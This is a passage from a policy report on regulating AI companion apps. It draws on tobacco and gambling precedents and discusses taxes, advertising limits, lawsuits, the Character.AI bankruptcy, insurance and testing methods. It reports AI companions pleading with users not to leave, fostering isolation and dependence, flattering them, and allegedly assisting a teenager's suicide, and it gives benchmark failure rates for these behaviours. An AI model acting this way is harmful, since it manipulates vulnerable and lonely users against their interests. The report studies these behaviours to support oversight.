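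The price of a game to a gambler is the share of their stakes that the site keeps, so they don't see this duty as a separate charge. Suppose a man bets £1,000 a month on a site that keeps 5%, so he loses £50. If the site recovers the tax by keeping 6%, the price rises by a fifth. Burton and colleagues cite a British elasticity estimate of −1.5 for online gaming. A customer who responded that strongly would bet 30% less and lose £42. Someone who gambles compulsively might not cut back at all, and would then lose £60 instead of £50. Burton and colleagues found no systematic reviews of gambling taxes, and little research on heavy consumers of any of the products they covered.

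The early figures show that the duty raises money, but not that it reduces gambling:

- Online casinos won £1.61 billion from customers between April and June 2026, as Evans (2026), in *UK gambling yield reaches £4.7 billion as betting premises numbers fall*, reports. The figure for the same months of 2025 was £1.4 billion, according to the Gambling Commission's *Industry Statistics*.
- Growth before the duty rose was similar, at 14.8% in 2025–26 (Tupikova (2026), in *UK Gambling Yield Hit a Record £17.5bn*).
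- Receipts from the duty reached £590 million in July, 108% more than a year earlier, by the count in Tupikova (2026), in *Remote Gaming Duty Receipts Doubled to £590m in July*. The new rate alone would explain a rise of 90%.
- Entain, which owns Ladbrokes and Coral, increased its online revenue by 7% in the first half of 2026, but its underlying earnings fell by 2% (GBC's *UK tax rise puts pressure on Gibraltar’s Gaming sector*).

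Customers' losses could have kept growing because people gambled more or because sites paid out less. The Gambling Commission published operators' data on changes in gambling behaviour, but its *Market overview* (2026) ended that series with March 2026, just before the duty rose. The official totals also leave out illegal sites. H2 Gambling Capital (2025), an industry consultancy, forecast that the tax changes would reduce the legal share of the market to 84%, but it is too early to check that forecast.

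### A levy on hours of use

Smokers pay for each extra cigarette, and gamblers can expect to lose money on each extra bet, but companion users on a flat subscription pay nothing for an extra hour. A tax that raises their monthly fee gives them a reason to cancel but no reason to chat less. It doesn't affect people who use a free version.

A levy on hours would work on the company instead. Suppose an extra hour of chat makes a user one percentage point more likely to renew a $10 subscription, which is worth 10 cents to the company, and that the computing costs 4 cents. The company gains 6 cents from the hour. An app that earned 10 cents an hour from advertising would gain the same. The government could charge the company 15 cents for every hour a user spends beyond 30 in a month, or it could tax revenue:

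| Measure | Company's gain from an extra hour, up to 30 hours | Beyond 30 hours |
|---|---|---|
| No levy | 6 cents | 6 cents |
| 15 cents per hour beyond 30 hours | 6 cents | −9 cents |
| 10% of revenue | 5 cents | 5 cents |
| 40% of revenue | 2 cents | 2 cents |

Only the hourly levy turns the gain into a loss. A company that paid it would have a reason to let heavy users leave, and perhaps to stop rewarding clingy replies in training.

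But the levy would apply in the same way to helpful and harmful hours. A woman who is housebound by illness and chats for 90 hours a month would cost the company $9 in levy, nearly her whole fee. The company might charge her more, cut her off at 30 hours or make her companion duller after that. A student who uses the app for 20 hours a month and has tried five times to quit would cost the company nothing in levy. Under a daily threshold, a man who spends four hours one Sunday rehearsing what to say at a custody hearing would count as a heavy user, even if he didn't open the app again for weeks.

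Companies could also avoid the levy by running two apps and moving users from one to the other after 30 hours. To stop this, the government would need to track each person across apps, with the same loss of privacy as a shared time limit.

No jurisdiction appears to have tried a levy on the time people spend with a companion. Bloomberg Tax's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* reported in 2026 that nobody had formally introduced an AI tax bill in Congress, and the ideas it describes are mostly about lost jobs. The nearest proposal is a "token tax", which the law firm Squire Patton Boggs describes as a levy on AI usage, whether or not that usage replaces anyone's job. It would fall mainly on uses other than companionship, because an afternoon of automated programming can consume far more tokens than an evening of conversation.

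In the commentary *Gen Alpha can't write emails to grandma without ChatGPT*, May (2026) calls for a "Digital Harm Tax" on compulsive design features. This would target the problem more directly than a tax on hours of use. But a legislature that could define these features precisely enough to tax them could usually ban them, which would be simpler.

### A levy on revenue

A tax on revenue is much easier to collect because companies already keep accounts, but it would do little to change design. Even at 40%, the company in the table still gains from every extra hour, so it would keep trying to increase users' hours. The tax would also raise nothing from a start-up funded entirely by investors. The maker of a general chatbot would have to work out how much of its revenue came from companionship.

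Britain's approach to gambling suggests a better tax, with different rates for different kinds of income. A government could tax flat subscriptions lightly and tax advertising and in-chat purchases heavily. Companies would then have a reason to prefer subscriptions, which don't directly bring in more money when people use the product for longer.

If companies passed the tax on, young and poor users would probably be the first to leave, as with cigarettes. For tobacco, this supports the tax and answers the objection that it is unfair to poor people, because quitting improves their health. That answer doesn't apply to companions, because nobody has shown that isolated people on low incomes are better off without one. Some users would also switch to free, legal models that run on their own computers and that a tax on companies wouldn't cover.

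### Limits on paid intimacy and in-chat purchases

In-app purchases are the closest equivalent in AI companions to a gambler's stake, because the company earns more each time the user pays. Some apps already sell outfits, random prizes or a closer relationship with a character. Regulators can measure spending, so spending limits avoid the difficulty of judging how many hours of use are too many.

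China limited how much minors can spend on video games in 2019. Children aged 8 to 15 may spend at most 200 yuan a month (about $28), and those aged 16 and 17 at most 400. A law on AI companions could set a similar cap for minors and let adults choose their own, with a delay before any increase takes effect. It could also require prices in real money instead of gems or coins, which make it harder to see what a purchase costs.

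Regulators should ban some sales, such as charging a user to end an argument that the companion started, or having the companion itself ask for money. They could also ban the sale of random prizes, but they would need to enforce the ban. Belgium decided in 2018 that paid "loot boxes", which give players random items in games, were illegal gambling. The researcher Leon Xiao later found them in 82 of the 100 highest-earning iPhone games there.

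Colorado's HB 1263 goes beyond purchases. According to Ambrose, it prohibits points or rewards at unpredictable intervals that encourage engagement. Ambrose would rather require parental controls, but accepts that rewards for time spent chatting may lead children to give up sleep. The Colorado rule covers the feature that makes slot machines so absorbing, and an educational bot could still congratulate a child on a good mark.

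None of these limits would affect a company that sells only a flat subscription. A rule requiring the same price for everyone could still protect its customers. Without one, the company could use private conversations to estimate how attached each user is and charge the most attached users more to renew.

### Advertising inside conversations

A ban on advertising in companion conversations would remove the most direct payment for longer use. In the earlier example, an app that earned 10 cents an hour from advertising would lose 4 cents on every extra hour if it couldn't run ads. The ban would also stop a character from selling things to a user who trusts it. She is likely to give more weight to a recommendation from a character she thinks of as her boyfriend than to a banner ad.

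Tobacco companies' response to partial bans suggests that an advertising ban has to be worded broadly. If the law covered only banners, a company could pay for a character to mention a brand of coffee, sponsor the character, or use what someone says about her divorce to target advertisements on another site. On a general chatbot, the ban would have to depend on the conversation, because the same user may want a recipe and later want comfort. OpenAI made a similar distinction in January 2026, when it announced that it would test advertisements in ChatGPT but promised not to show them to users under 18 or near sensitive subjects such as mental health.

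The main drawback of banning advertising is that some free versions depend on it. Without it, companies might charge users who can't afford to pay, or offer them a worse model. In the United States, courts protect truthful advertising, though less strongly than other speech. In its 2001 Massachusetts decision, the Supreme Court also struck down limits on outdoor advertising for cigars and smokeless tobacco on free speech grounds, because they restricted more speech than necessary. An advertising ban limited to intimate conversations would be easier to defend than one that covered every chatbot.

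### Marketing to lonely or young people

Lonely people are the natural market for AI companions and may also benefit most from them, so a rule that kept all advertisements away from them would make little sense. A regulator could instead forbid companies to target advertisements using signs of loneliness, bereavement or depression, such as a late-night search for how to get over a break-up. Lonely people could still see advertisements in public places, such as on buses. The regulator could check compliance in the advertising platform's records, which show the audience a company requested.

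Gambling rules offer a more specific model for advertising that might appeal to young people. Since October 2022, British gambling advertisements may not feature people or characters with strong appeal to under-18s, which rules out most Premier League footballers. The same test would stop a companion company from using a cartoon character that teenagers love in advertisements aimed at adults. It would be harder to apply to users' own posts. A teenager who shares a funny exchange with her companion advertises the app for free, and a regulator can do little about that unless the company paid her or gave her credits for the post.

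## Using liability and court-ordered disclosure

Design limits, age rules and taxes are meant to prevent harm, while liability applies afterwards, when an injured person, or a state acting for its residents, sues the company. A successful suit can win compensation for the victim and force the company to change its product. It can also uncover internal documents through discovery, the stage before trial when each side must hand over relevant records. Lawsuits against the tobacco industry did all of this, but only after more than forty years.

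### Four claims against a companion that pleads

In a hypothetical case, a man tells his AI companion every night that he has to sleep. It begs him to stay, saying it exists only for him, and he often stays. After a year he has lost his job and spent a month in hospital with depression. In the United States he could consider four kinds of legal claim, though the details vary by state.

To prove a design defect, a user must show that the design was unreasonably dangerous and injured him. Some courts ask whether the product was less safe than an ordinary user would expect. Others weigh its risks against its benefits, and often want proof that a safer design was feasible. Feasibility is easy to show here, because a plain farewell costs almost nothing and De Freitas and colleagues found a companion app that never pleaded with users to stay. It is much harder to prove that the app's pleas made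 him ill, because the illness may have been what kept him talking. Someone who had lost only sleep would probably have no case, because product liability usually requires physical injury or damage to property.

Courts also have to accept that an app is a product. The judge in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* let claims about the app's design proceed, but other courts needn't follow her. An EU directive that member states must adopt by 9 December 2026 treats software as a product and covers medically recognised psychological harm. Under it, if a company refuses to obey a court order to disclose evidence, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the company proves otherwise.

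A failure-to-warn claim requires a risk that the company knew or should have known about, an inadequate warning, and an injury that a proper warning would have prevented. Experiment logs could prove that the company knew about the risk. But the company could cite research showing that warnings rarely change behavior, and argue that this man would have stayed up anyway.

Negligence means that the company failed to take reasonable care and so caused the harm. American judges sometimes use a formula from a 1947 opinion by Judge Learned Hand, under which a company is careless if

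B < P × L

Here B is the burden of a precaution, P the probability of harm without it, and L the size of the loss. Suppose removing the pleading would cost a company $200,000 a year in cancelled subscriptions. If the pleading seriously harms one in a million of the app's 2 million users each year, at $500,000 a case, the expected loss is $1 million, which exceeds the cost of removing it, so the company was careless. If it harms one in 20 million, the expected loss is only $50,000 and the company was not careless. Nobody outside the companies can say which rate is closer to the truth, and the companies may not know either.

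The last claim, deceptive practice, covers statements or omissions likely to mislead a reasonable customer about something that matters to them. It is the easiest of the four for a public authority to bring because a state usually doesn't have to prove that anyone was injured. The company's advertising is a better target than the chatbot's plea, since most users know that a chatbot doesn't exist only for them. If the company advertised a companion that "puts your wellbeing first" while choosing versions by how well they retained users, its own launch memos would contradict that promise.

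### Forty years of failed tobacco suits

Smokers began suing cigarette makers in 1954. Over the next forty years they brought more than 800 claims and won only two at trial, and appeals courts overturned both. The companies argued that something else might have caused the smokers' cancer, and that smokers knew the risks and chose to smoke. The companies also refused to settle. A lawyer for R.J. Reynolds wrote in a 1988 memo that the companies won by making the other side spend all its money.

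Rose Cipollone, who had smoked since the 1940s, sued three tobacco companies in 1983 and died of lung cancer the next year. In 1988 a jury decided that she was 80% responsible for her own illness but awarded her husband $400,000. An appeals court overturned the award. In 1992 the Supreme Court allowed a new trial on parts of the case, but by then the family's lawyers had been paying for it for nine years, and the family dropped it.

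The Supreme Court also ruled that the federal law on pack warnings blocked claims that companies should have warned smokers more strongly after 1969, but not claims for fraud. A law that required warnings for smokers' benefit therefore shielded the companies from some lawsuits. A federal disclosure law for AI companions could similarly shield the companies that make them if it overrode state claims.

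The files that leaked from Brown & Williamson in 1994 made the companies' defence much harder to believe. Grady Carter, a retired air traffic controller with lung cancer, sued the company in Florida. The jury, which saw some of the papers, awarded him $750,000 in 1996. The company appealed for years and paid him about $1.1 million, including interest, in 2001. Carter was the first individual smoker to be paid damages by an American tobacco company.

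### The state suits and the 1998 settlement

In May 1994 Mississippi sued the tobacco industry to recover what it had spent on treating sick smokers, and most other states followed. The companies couldn't blame the plaintiff for choosing to smoke, because the plaintiff was a state. The state could also rely on statistics about thousands of patients instead of proving what had caused one person's cancer, and the states together could afford lengthy litigation. Minnesota's lawyers forced the companies to hand over tens of millions of pages of documents before that state's case settled in 1998.

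Mississippi, Florida, Texas and Minnesota settled separately for about $40 billion over 25 years. In November 1998 the four largest companies settled with the other 46 states on these terms:

- They would pay about $206 billion over the first 25 years, and continue paying after that, with adjustments for inflation and cigarette sales.
- They would stop using cartoons, billboards, transit advertisements and branded merchandise, and would not target young people.
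- They would close the industry's lobbying and research bodies and pay for a new foundation to campaign against smoking.
- They would put the documents from the lawsuits online. An archive at the University of California, San Francisco now holds more than 14 million.

Smokers paid most of the cost of the two tobacco settlements, which came to $246 billion over 25 years, or about $9.8 billion a year. Americans were buying roughly 20 billion packs a year, so the cost was just under 50 cents a pack. On the day of the November settlement, the largest companies raised their wholesale prices by 45 cents a pack.

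In effect, the states had raised the tobacco tax without a vote, and smoking fell as it does after a tax rise. Cigarette sales dropped by about 10% in 1999. Sloan and Trogdon (2004) estimated that by 2002 the settlement had reduced smoking by 13% among people aged 18 to 20 and over 65, and by less in other age groups. The share of high school pupils who smoked fell from 36% in 1997 to 22% in 2003, though state taxes and the new campaigns also contributed.

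The marketing limits were less successful. Companies' spending on advertising and promotion more than doubled, from $6.7 billion in 1998 to $15.1 billion in 2003, and most of it went on price discounts. The settlement also did not require states to spend their payments on prevention, and they have spent only a few per cent that way. Because the payments shrink when cigarette sales fall, the states also gained a financial interest in people continuing to smoke.

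States can't easily bring a similar suit over AI companions. For the tobacco suit, they had bills for treating smokers and decades of research linking those bills to cigarettes. No state knows what it has spent on people harmed by AI companions, so state cases against AI developers rely mainly on consumer protection law.

### Corrections that took 17 years

The federal racketeering case, *United States v. Philip Morris*, produced the findings on nicotine and "light" cigarettes, but the remedies were much weaker. The government wanted the companies to give up $280 billion in past profits, but an appeals court ruled in 2005 that the racketeering law allows only orders that prevent future violations. For the same reason, Judge Kessler decided in 2006 that she couldn't make the companies pay for a national programme to help smokers quit.

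She ordered them to drop words such as "light" and "low tar", keep internal documents open to the public, and publish corrective statements. The statements covered five subjects: the health effects of smoking, addiction, light cigarettes, how cigarettes are designed to deliver nicotine, and second-hand smoke.

The companies fought over the wording for more than a decade. In 2015, an appeals court removed an introduction that said the companies had deliberately deceived the public. The statements appeared in newspapers and on television from November 2017, when many young people had stopped reading newspapers or watching television. Chido-Amajuoyi and colleagues (2019) found that about 40% of American adults had seen them. Signs did not start going up in about 220,000 shops until October 2023, 17 years after the judgment, and could be removed in mid-2025.

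A chatbot company could deliver a correction to every user overnight, inside the app. A court that orders one should therefore set the exact text and a start date in the judgment. If the law allows, it should also require the company to display the correction during any appeal over the wording, so that the appeal doesn't delay it for years.

### Why gamblers have rarely won

Gambling companies have faced nothing like the tobacco settlement, because courts have rarely accepted that these companies must protect customers from their own gambling. In *Calvert v William Hill*, Graham Calvert, an English greyhound trainer, had asked the bookmaker to bar him from telephone betting. Its staff failed to bar him, and he lost about £2 million. The courts accepted that William Hill had taken on a duty by agreeing to exclude him, and had breached it. His claim still failed, at trial and on appeal in 2008,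 because the judges thought he would have ruined himself with another bookmaker.

*Stevens v. MTR Gaming Group* dealt more directly with product design. Scott Stevens killed himself in 2012 after embezzling from his employer to play slot machines, and his widow sued both the casino and a maker of the machines. West Virginia's highest court decided in 2016 that neither had a duty to protect him from compulsive gambling, partly because the state legislature already regulated the machines in detail.

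Both arguments could defeat a companion user's claim. A developer could argue that the user would have found another flattering app, as Calvert would have found another bookmaker. Relying on *Stevens*, it could also argue that the legislature, by passing a companion law, has already decided which protections users get. A legislature can prevent this second argument by stating in the law that compliance is no defence to a private claim.

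Public authorities have had more success, or at least more options. In 2023, William Hill Group businesses agreed to pay £19.2 million after Britain's regulator found, among other failures, that a new customer could spend £23,000 in twenty minutes without any checks. The payment didn't depend on a gambler proving that he would have stopped. In the United States, Baltimore sued DraftKings and FanDuel in April 2025 under its consumer protection law, alleging that the companies identify problem gamblers and target them with promotions. Suing under consumer protection law avoids the question of a general duty of care. It could also suit AI companions, since a company able to predict which users will renew can also recognise those struggling to leave.

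### Social media and chatbot suits

The most encouraging recent result for people suing over addictive design came in a social media case. A young woman argued in a Los Angeles court that Instagram and YouTube had hooked her as a child and damaged her mental health. Her lawyers focused on features such as endless scrolling because Section 230, a federal law from 1996, generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post. In March 2026 the jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded her $6 million. The trial judge upheld the verdict in June, and the case is now under appeal.

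The sum is small for companies of that size. Meta's revenue in 2024 was about $164 billion, so it takes in $6 million roughly every twenty minutes. But this was a test case, chosen to show how juries might react to thousands of similar ones. Her lawyers also showed the jury internal research and messages, as tobacco lawyers had done.

Section 230 is less likely to protect chatbot companies, because their own models generate the replies. But users write many of the characters on companion apps, so a company could argue that a clingy character is partly a user's work.

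| Case | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Young woman v. Meta and YouTube | $6 million verdict, upheld by the trial judge in June, under appeal |
| Megan Garcia v. Character.AI and Google | Settled and dismissed, with no verdict |
| Other families v. Character.AI | Several settled in 2026, with no verdict |
| Kentucky v. Character.AI | Filed in January 2026; the company is now bankrupt |
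| Private suits v. OpenAI | More than a dozen filed; no verdict reported |
| Florida v. OpenAI | Filed in June 2026 |
| Eight other states v. OpenAI | Filed on 14 October 2026 |

Garcia's suit over her son's death prompted others, including one over the death of a 13-year-old girl in Colorado. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families, on terms they didn't publish. The court dismissed Garcia's case in October, according to *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* (Jones, 2026). By settling, the families avoided years of appeals, but there was no jury finding about the app's design and no public archive of the company's documents.

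The best-known private suit against OpenAI comes from the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died in April 2025. They allege that ChatGPT discouraged him from confiding in his family and helped him plan his suicide. OpenAI replied in court that he had broken its terms of use, that his suicidal thoughts had begun years earlier, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Tobacco companies used the same two defences, that something else caused the harm and that the customer was responsible. These defences may work less well when the customer is a child and the jury can read the complete conversations.

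The eight states that sued OpenAI on 14 October argue that it presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it wasn't. Their complaints describe conversations in which ChatGPT encouraged delusions or gave dangerous medical advice, and others in which it assisted suicide and violence or failed to discourage them. According to Tech Policy Press, OpenAI replied that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on policies for the whole industry. The states have the easier legal theory, but they will still need OpenAI's records to prove what it knew.

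### When the developer cannot pay

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October, two days before those suits. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*.

Running costs seem to have damaged Character.AI more than lawsuits did. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) repeats figures that 404 Media took from the chief executive's court declaration. From January to August 2026, the company spent $56.1 million on computing, or about $7 million a month. Its total revenue had never exceeded $5.3 million a month, even after it added advertising and in-app purchases. It would have lost money without any lawsuits, so the bankruptcy is poor evidence that liability destroys companion companies. It also shows that a companion can hold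 millions of people's attention and still lose money.

The company auctioned its assets, and Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC won the app with an offer worth more than $32 million, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) puts the cash portion at $24.7 million. Disney won a licence to some of the technology for $20 million. The court has not yet approved either sale. It will hear objections on 7 and 8 December, and the company hopes to complete the sales around the end of the month.

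Bankruptcy pauses most private lawsuits, and an injured user without a mortgage or similar security over the company's assets is paid alongside other ordinary creditors. Character.AI owed more than $50 million when it filed, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. The two sales would bring in $44.7 million in cash, before deducting legal fees and losses since October. If $24 million were left for $60 million of equally ranked debts, someone with a $10 million claim would get $4 million.

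She also couldn't easily sue the new owner. According to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), the company asked to sell its assets "free and clear of all liens, claims, interests, and encumbrances". A court order approving such a sale usually leaves old claims with the old company, but there are exceptions. General Motors went through a similar sale in 2009 without telling drivers about a faulty ignition switch, and an appeals court later let some of them sue the new company. A user who hasn't yet connected an injury to the chatbot might make the same argument.

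A second defendant with money helps plaintiffs. Garcia also sued Google, which made a $2.7 billion deal with Character.AI in 2024 and rehired its founders (Dupré, 2026, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*). Most companion start-ups have no such partner.

The company held conversations from more than 21 million US accounts, 2.1 million of them registered to minors. Some users had confided in "therapist" and "physician" characters about self-harm and eating disorders. Each chat is linked to a profile, and sometimes to a risk score the company had given the user. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026) reports that 42 attorneys general objected to the sale in November. The terms proposed at the time would not have required the buyer to follow the existing privacy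 policy or honour deletion requests.

The states pointed to that policy's promise that "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration". The company argued that the policy allowed it to transfer data with the business, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026). In October, the judge encouraged the company to consider an independent privacy ombudsman but did not insist on one. Jones reports that an official who oversees bankruptcy cases appointed one on 18 November, less than two weeks before the auction.

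The company now says that no accounts or data of under-18 users will go to the buyer. This concession depends on knowing who is under 18. According to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), the states had warned the court that the company lacked adequate age checks from 2022 to 2025 and had probably recorded many children as adults. The chats of a 14-year-old who entered a false birth year could therefore be sold along with those of adults.

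Deleting chats also leaves in place the models that the company trained on them. Jones wants the court to consider ordering the company to destroy those models, a remedy the Federal Trade Commission has used before. In 2022, for example, the commission made WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, destroy models it had built with data collected from children under 13. A court could do the same to a reward model trained to keep people talking, which would hurt a company more than a modest fine. But users attached to a character could lose it when the model is destroyed.

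Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for minors was voluntary, and the states noted that a buyer could reverse it at any time. In October they listed nine conditions for a buyer, including better age checks, crisis safeguards and the removal of characters that pose as doctors. *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (Rijo, 2026) found that the company's standard sale contract contained none of these conditions. Under the contract, investigations by attorneys general would also not count as a serious problem with the business.

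The buyer says it is committed to high safety standards, but it was created only the day before Character.AI chose it as the opening bidder. Its backer, a New York investment firm, was named only because the judge required it. Disney has said it will hire most of the staff, according to *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Dupré, 2026). The people who know how the safeguards work may therefore not go with the app.

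Duties written into law are much more likely to survive the sale of a company than promises it made on its own or in a private settlement. California's companion law will apply to the new owner as it did to the old one, whatever the sale contract says. Bankruptcy doesn't stop a state from enforcing its safety laws either, although the state must seek payment of any fines alongside other creditors.

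The sale also puts evidence at risk. The states complained that bidders had received information about Character.AI's safety failures that the court and the public had not seen. A regulator should ask the court to preserve the experiment logs, reward models and internal messages before the sale closes, because the old company will soon have no staff to look for them and the buyer will have little reason to.

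### What lawsuits do better and worse than rules

Liability is the only approach that compensates people who were harmed. A rule on how AI companions respond when users say goodbye might protect the next user, but it would not help a family that has already lost a child. Lawsuits have also been the best way so far to uncover what companies knew, as the tobacco cases showed.

Neither advantage is certain, because a company can settle a case before its documents become public. Judges could limit this by refusing to seal records that concern public safety. A legislature could go further and require any company that settles a death claim to give its training records to the regulator, which could keep trade secrets confidential. Some companies would then be less willing to settle, so families might wait longer for compensation.

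Lawsuits usually take longer than regulation. New York's new restrictions take effect about two months after the governor signed them, while Carter waited more than five years for his cheque. Rules can also be slow, as the long court fight over picture warnings on American cigarette packs showed. Even so, a rule sets out what every company must do from a certain date, whereas a verdict shows only what one jury thought of one product.

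Juries can also reach very different results. In 2014 a Florida jury awarded a smoker's widow $23.6 billion in punitive damages. The judge cut this to $16.9 million, and an appeals court then threw out the verdict. Other widows with similar cases got nothing. A developer would struggle to tell from such results how much to spend on safety.

Small harms rarely reach court. No lawyer would take a case over the extra minute or so that a companion keeps a user by manipulating her when she says goodbye, even if the company did this to 5 million people every night. A law can address this by setting a fixed sum for each violation. California's companion law lets an injured user claim $1,000 per violation if her actual losses are smaller, but it doesn't prohibit companions from pleading with users to stay.

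Liability also deters a company only if the company expects to pay. Imagine a feature that earns $6 million a year and does $1 million of harm to each of 100 people. If one victim in twenty sues and wins, the company pays $5 million and still profits from the feature. A court could correct for this by using punitive damages to multiply each award by twenty. But if the company has only $4 million in assets, it can't lose more than that, however large the award.

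### Requiring insurance

A legislature could address that last problem by requiring companion developers to carry liability insurance, as most states require of drivers. The insurer would then pay victims if the developer went bankrupt, and it would have a reason to inspect the product. Suppose it expects one $4 million claim a year for every 2 million users of an app that pleads, and half as many for an app that doesn't. Before the insurer's own costs, an app with 5 million users would cost $10 million a year to insure with the pleading and $5 million without it, and the developer would start paying long before any case reached a jury.

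To set those premiums, insurers must be able to estimate the risk. They have long records of car crashes but almost none of deaths linked to chatbots. In late 2025 several large American insurers asked regulators for permission to exclude AI from ordinary business policies. If a law required cover that nobody would sell at a reasonable price, it would shut out start-ups and leave the market to companies like OpenAI and Google. Requiring a modest minimum of cover that rises with the number of users would reduce this problem. The law could also let small developers pay into a shared fund, though careful developers would then subsidise careless ones.

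Many liability policies cover only claims made while the policy is in force. A teenager harmed in 2026 might sue in 2029, three years after the developer stopped paying premiums, and get nothing. To prevent this, the law would have to require either cover for any harm that happened during the policy, whenever the claim is made, or several years of extra cover after a company closes. Insurance also generally doesn't pay for deliberate wrongdoing. If a claimant's lawyers proved that a developer had meant to harm its users, the insurer could refuse to pay, so the lawyers might do better to prove only that the developer was careless.

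## Testing companions and measuring whether the rules work

Someone has to measure how a companion behaves before an insurer can charge more to cover a clingy one or a regulator can fine its maker. The regulator also has to measure the rule's effect on users, because they may be no better off even if every company complies.

### Ways to test a companion

The simplest test is a scripted goodbye, which De Freitas and colleagues used on six companion apps. They started each test with a new profile or a fresh conversation so that nothing carried over. Two people judged every reply, and their agreement was at least 0.91, where 1 is perfect, so an inspector could count manipulative replies quite reliably. But testing with a new account can't show how the app treats someone who has used it every night for six months.

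Some kinds of pressure are visible only over many conversations. One woman interviewed for *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) said her companion constantly asked her to reassure him of her love. A single request like that would look harmless in an audit. *From Reliance to Overreliance* makes the same point about replies that encourage a user to withdraw from other people, and argues for judging patterns across conversations.

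A tester could look for such patterns by having an AI model play the same lonely student for thirty evenings, with the companion's memory switched on. On the twelfth evening the student tells the companion that a classmate has invited her to a party, and on the twentieth she says she would rather see friends than chat. The tester records whether the companion encourages her to go and how often it asks for reassurance, then compares the first week with the last.

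Testing a real app this way is slow because some of its behaviour depends on the clock. Rauh and colleagues, for example, stayed away from each app for 4 hours and then for 25 to see which notifications it sent. Testing thirty evenings of use would take thirty days, and the company might replace the model before the test ended. A regulator could avoid the delay by requiring companies to provide a test copy of the app with an adjustable clock.

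In a paired test, a tester runs the same scripts on an old and a new version of a chatbot. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) used an identical protocol to test two consecutive versions of five of the 17 chatbots it covered. Chatbots vary their replies at random, so a tester has to repeat each script many times. Paired tests can catch changes that a fixed limit misses. If an update raised an app's rate of manipulative goodbyes from 1% to 4%, the app would still be under a 5% limit, but a paired test would show the increase.

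Usage records show how companions responded to real users. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) used about 47,000 turns of real conversation to estimate how three systems respond to vulnerable users. GPT-4.1 tended to give advice, Replika asked questions and stayed present, and Character.AI mixed several approaches. Responses also seemed to differ with users' psychological risks and their bond with the companion. But someone has to examine very private conversations to learn this. The regulator should choose the sample instead of the company, and have software remove names before anyone reads it.

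All these methods examine the companion's words, but finding out which words matter still requires an experiment on people. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes a useful testbed that plants manipulative tactics at set turns of a live conversation and gives the participant a choice straight after each one, such as whether to accept the AI's suggestion. It also includes neutral choices so that participants don't learn to expect a trick at every choice.

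### What current benchmarks show

A benchmark is a standard set of tests for comparing models. The broadest one for effects on users is *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, by Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026). They tested ten recent models on 809 helpful or harmful behaviours. One AI model played a teenage or adult user for up to six turns, and another judged whether the behaviour had occurred. The simulated user had to do something specific at chosen turns, such as push back or reveal a key fact, so that every model faced a similar test.

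The models did badly on several behaviours that matter for companions:

| Harmful behaviour | Conversations in which the models avoided it |
|---|---|
| Inviting the user to continue or come back | 1.7% |
| Pet names and endearments | 13.3% |
| Encouraging social isolation | 23.3% |
| Excessive flattery and praise | 36.7% |

Claude Sonnet 5 did best on a group of twelve behaviours linked to emotional dependence, but it avoided them in only 43 of 72 conversations. Some failures appeared only under pressure. Gemini 3.7 Flash at first distinguished its replies from human understanding, but when the user kept comparing it with her sister, it called itself a "much cleaner, more responsive outlet than a flawed human conversation".

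These rates don't show how often the behaviours occur in ordinary use, because the simulated users were trying to provoke them. Each model was also tested on each behaviour in only six conversations, too few to rank two models on flattery, for example. The AI judge agreed with the majority of human experts in 83.3% of the cases used to check it. Outside experts found the example conversations adequate in 20 of 33 assessments. A failure rate of 98% may also mean that a criterion is too broad. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues want to recheck another group of criteria that no model passed.

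*CompanionBench* (Liu, Chai and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 28 models provide emotional support. Its simulated user holds back what troubles her most until the model earns her trust. In one example, a woman says she is terrified of getting married. If the model tells her the couple will be very happy, she closes up. If it recognises that she fears losing her own say, she explains more.

GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4 shared first place in English. Models built for role-play ranked near the bottom, and GPT-4o came second to last in both English and Chinese. The most common failure was warmth without substance, such as empty encouragement. Even the best models were relatively weak at challenging a user constructively.

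That weakness is close to sycophancy, and there is still little benchmark evidence on sycophancy. ImpactBench includes a sycophancy test but pools its results with eight other tests. Its public label gives GPT-5.6 Luna a B− and Claude Sonnet 5 a B for avoiding sycophancy, but a regulator can't tell from a letter grade how either model behaves when a user describes a quarrel with her husband.

CompanionBench covers only a single conversation of twenty turns and has no human baseline. AI judges also favoured models from their own developers by 0.2 to 0.3 points, a bias the team tried to correct. Liu and colleagues warn that a high score doesn't certify safety. Users may also become more attached to a companion that scores well, because the benchmark rewards models that get users to confide in them.

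Both benchmarks test models rather than finished apps, which add their own instructions, memory and notifications. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) tested the Replika app in 1,674 dialogues with simulated users and found that its supportive or mirroring replies could reinforce harmful behaviour. A regulator can use model benchmarks to decide what to investigate, but it should base penalties on tests of the app itself.

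### An audit with a 5% ceiling

Suppose a rule allows manipulative replies to at most 5% of goodbyes, and an inspector finds 40 in 1,000. The measured rate is 4%, but another 1,000 goodbyes would give a slightly different figure. The usual formula for a 95% interval is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

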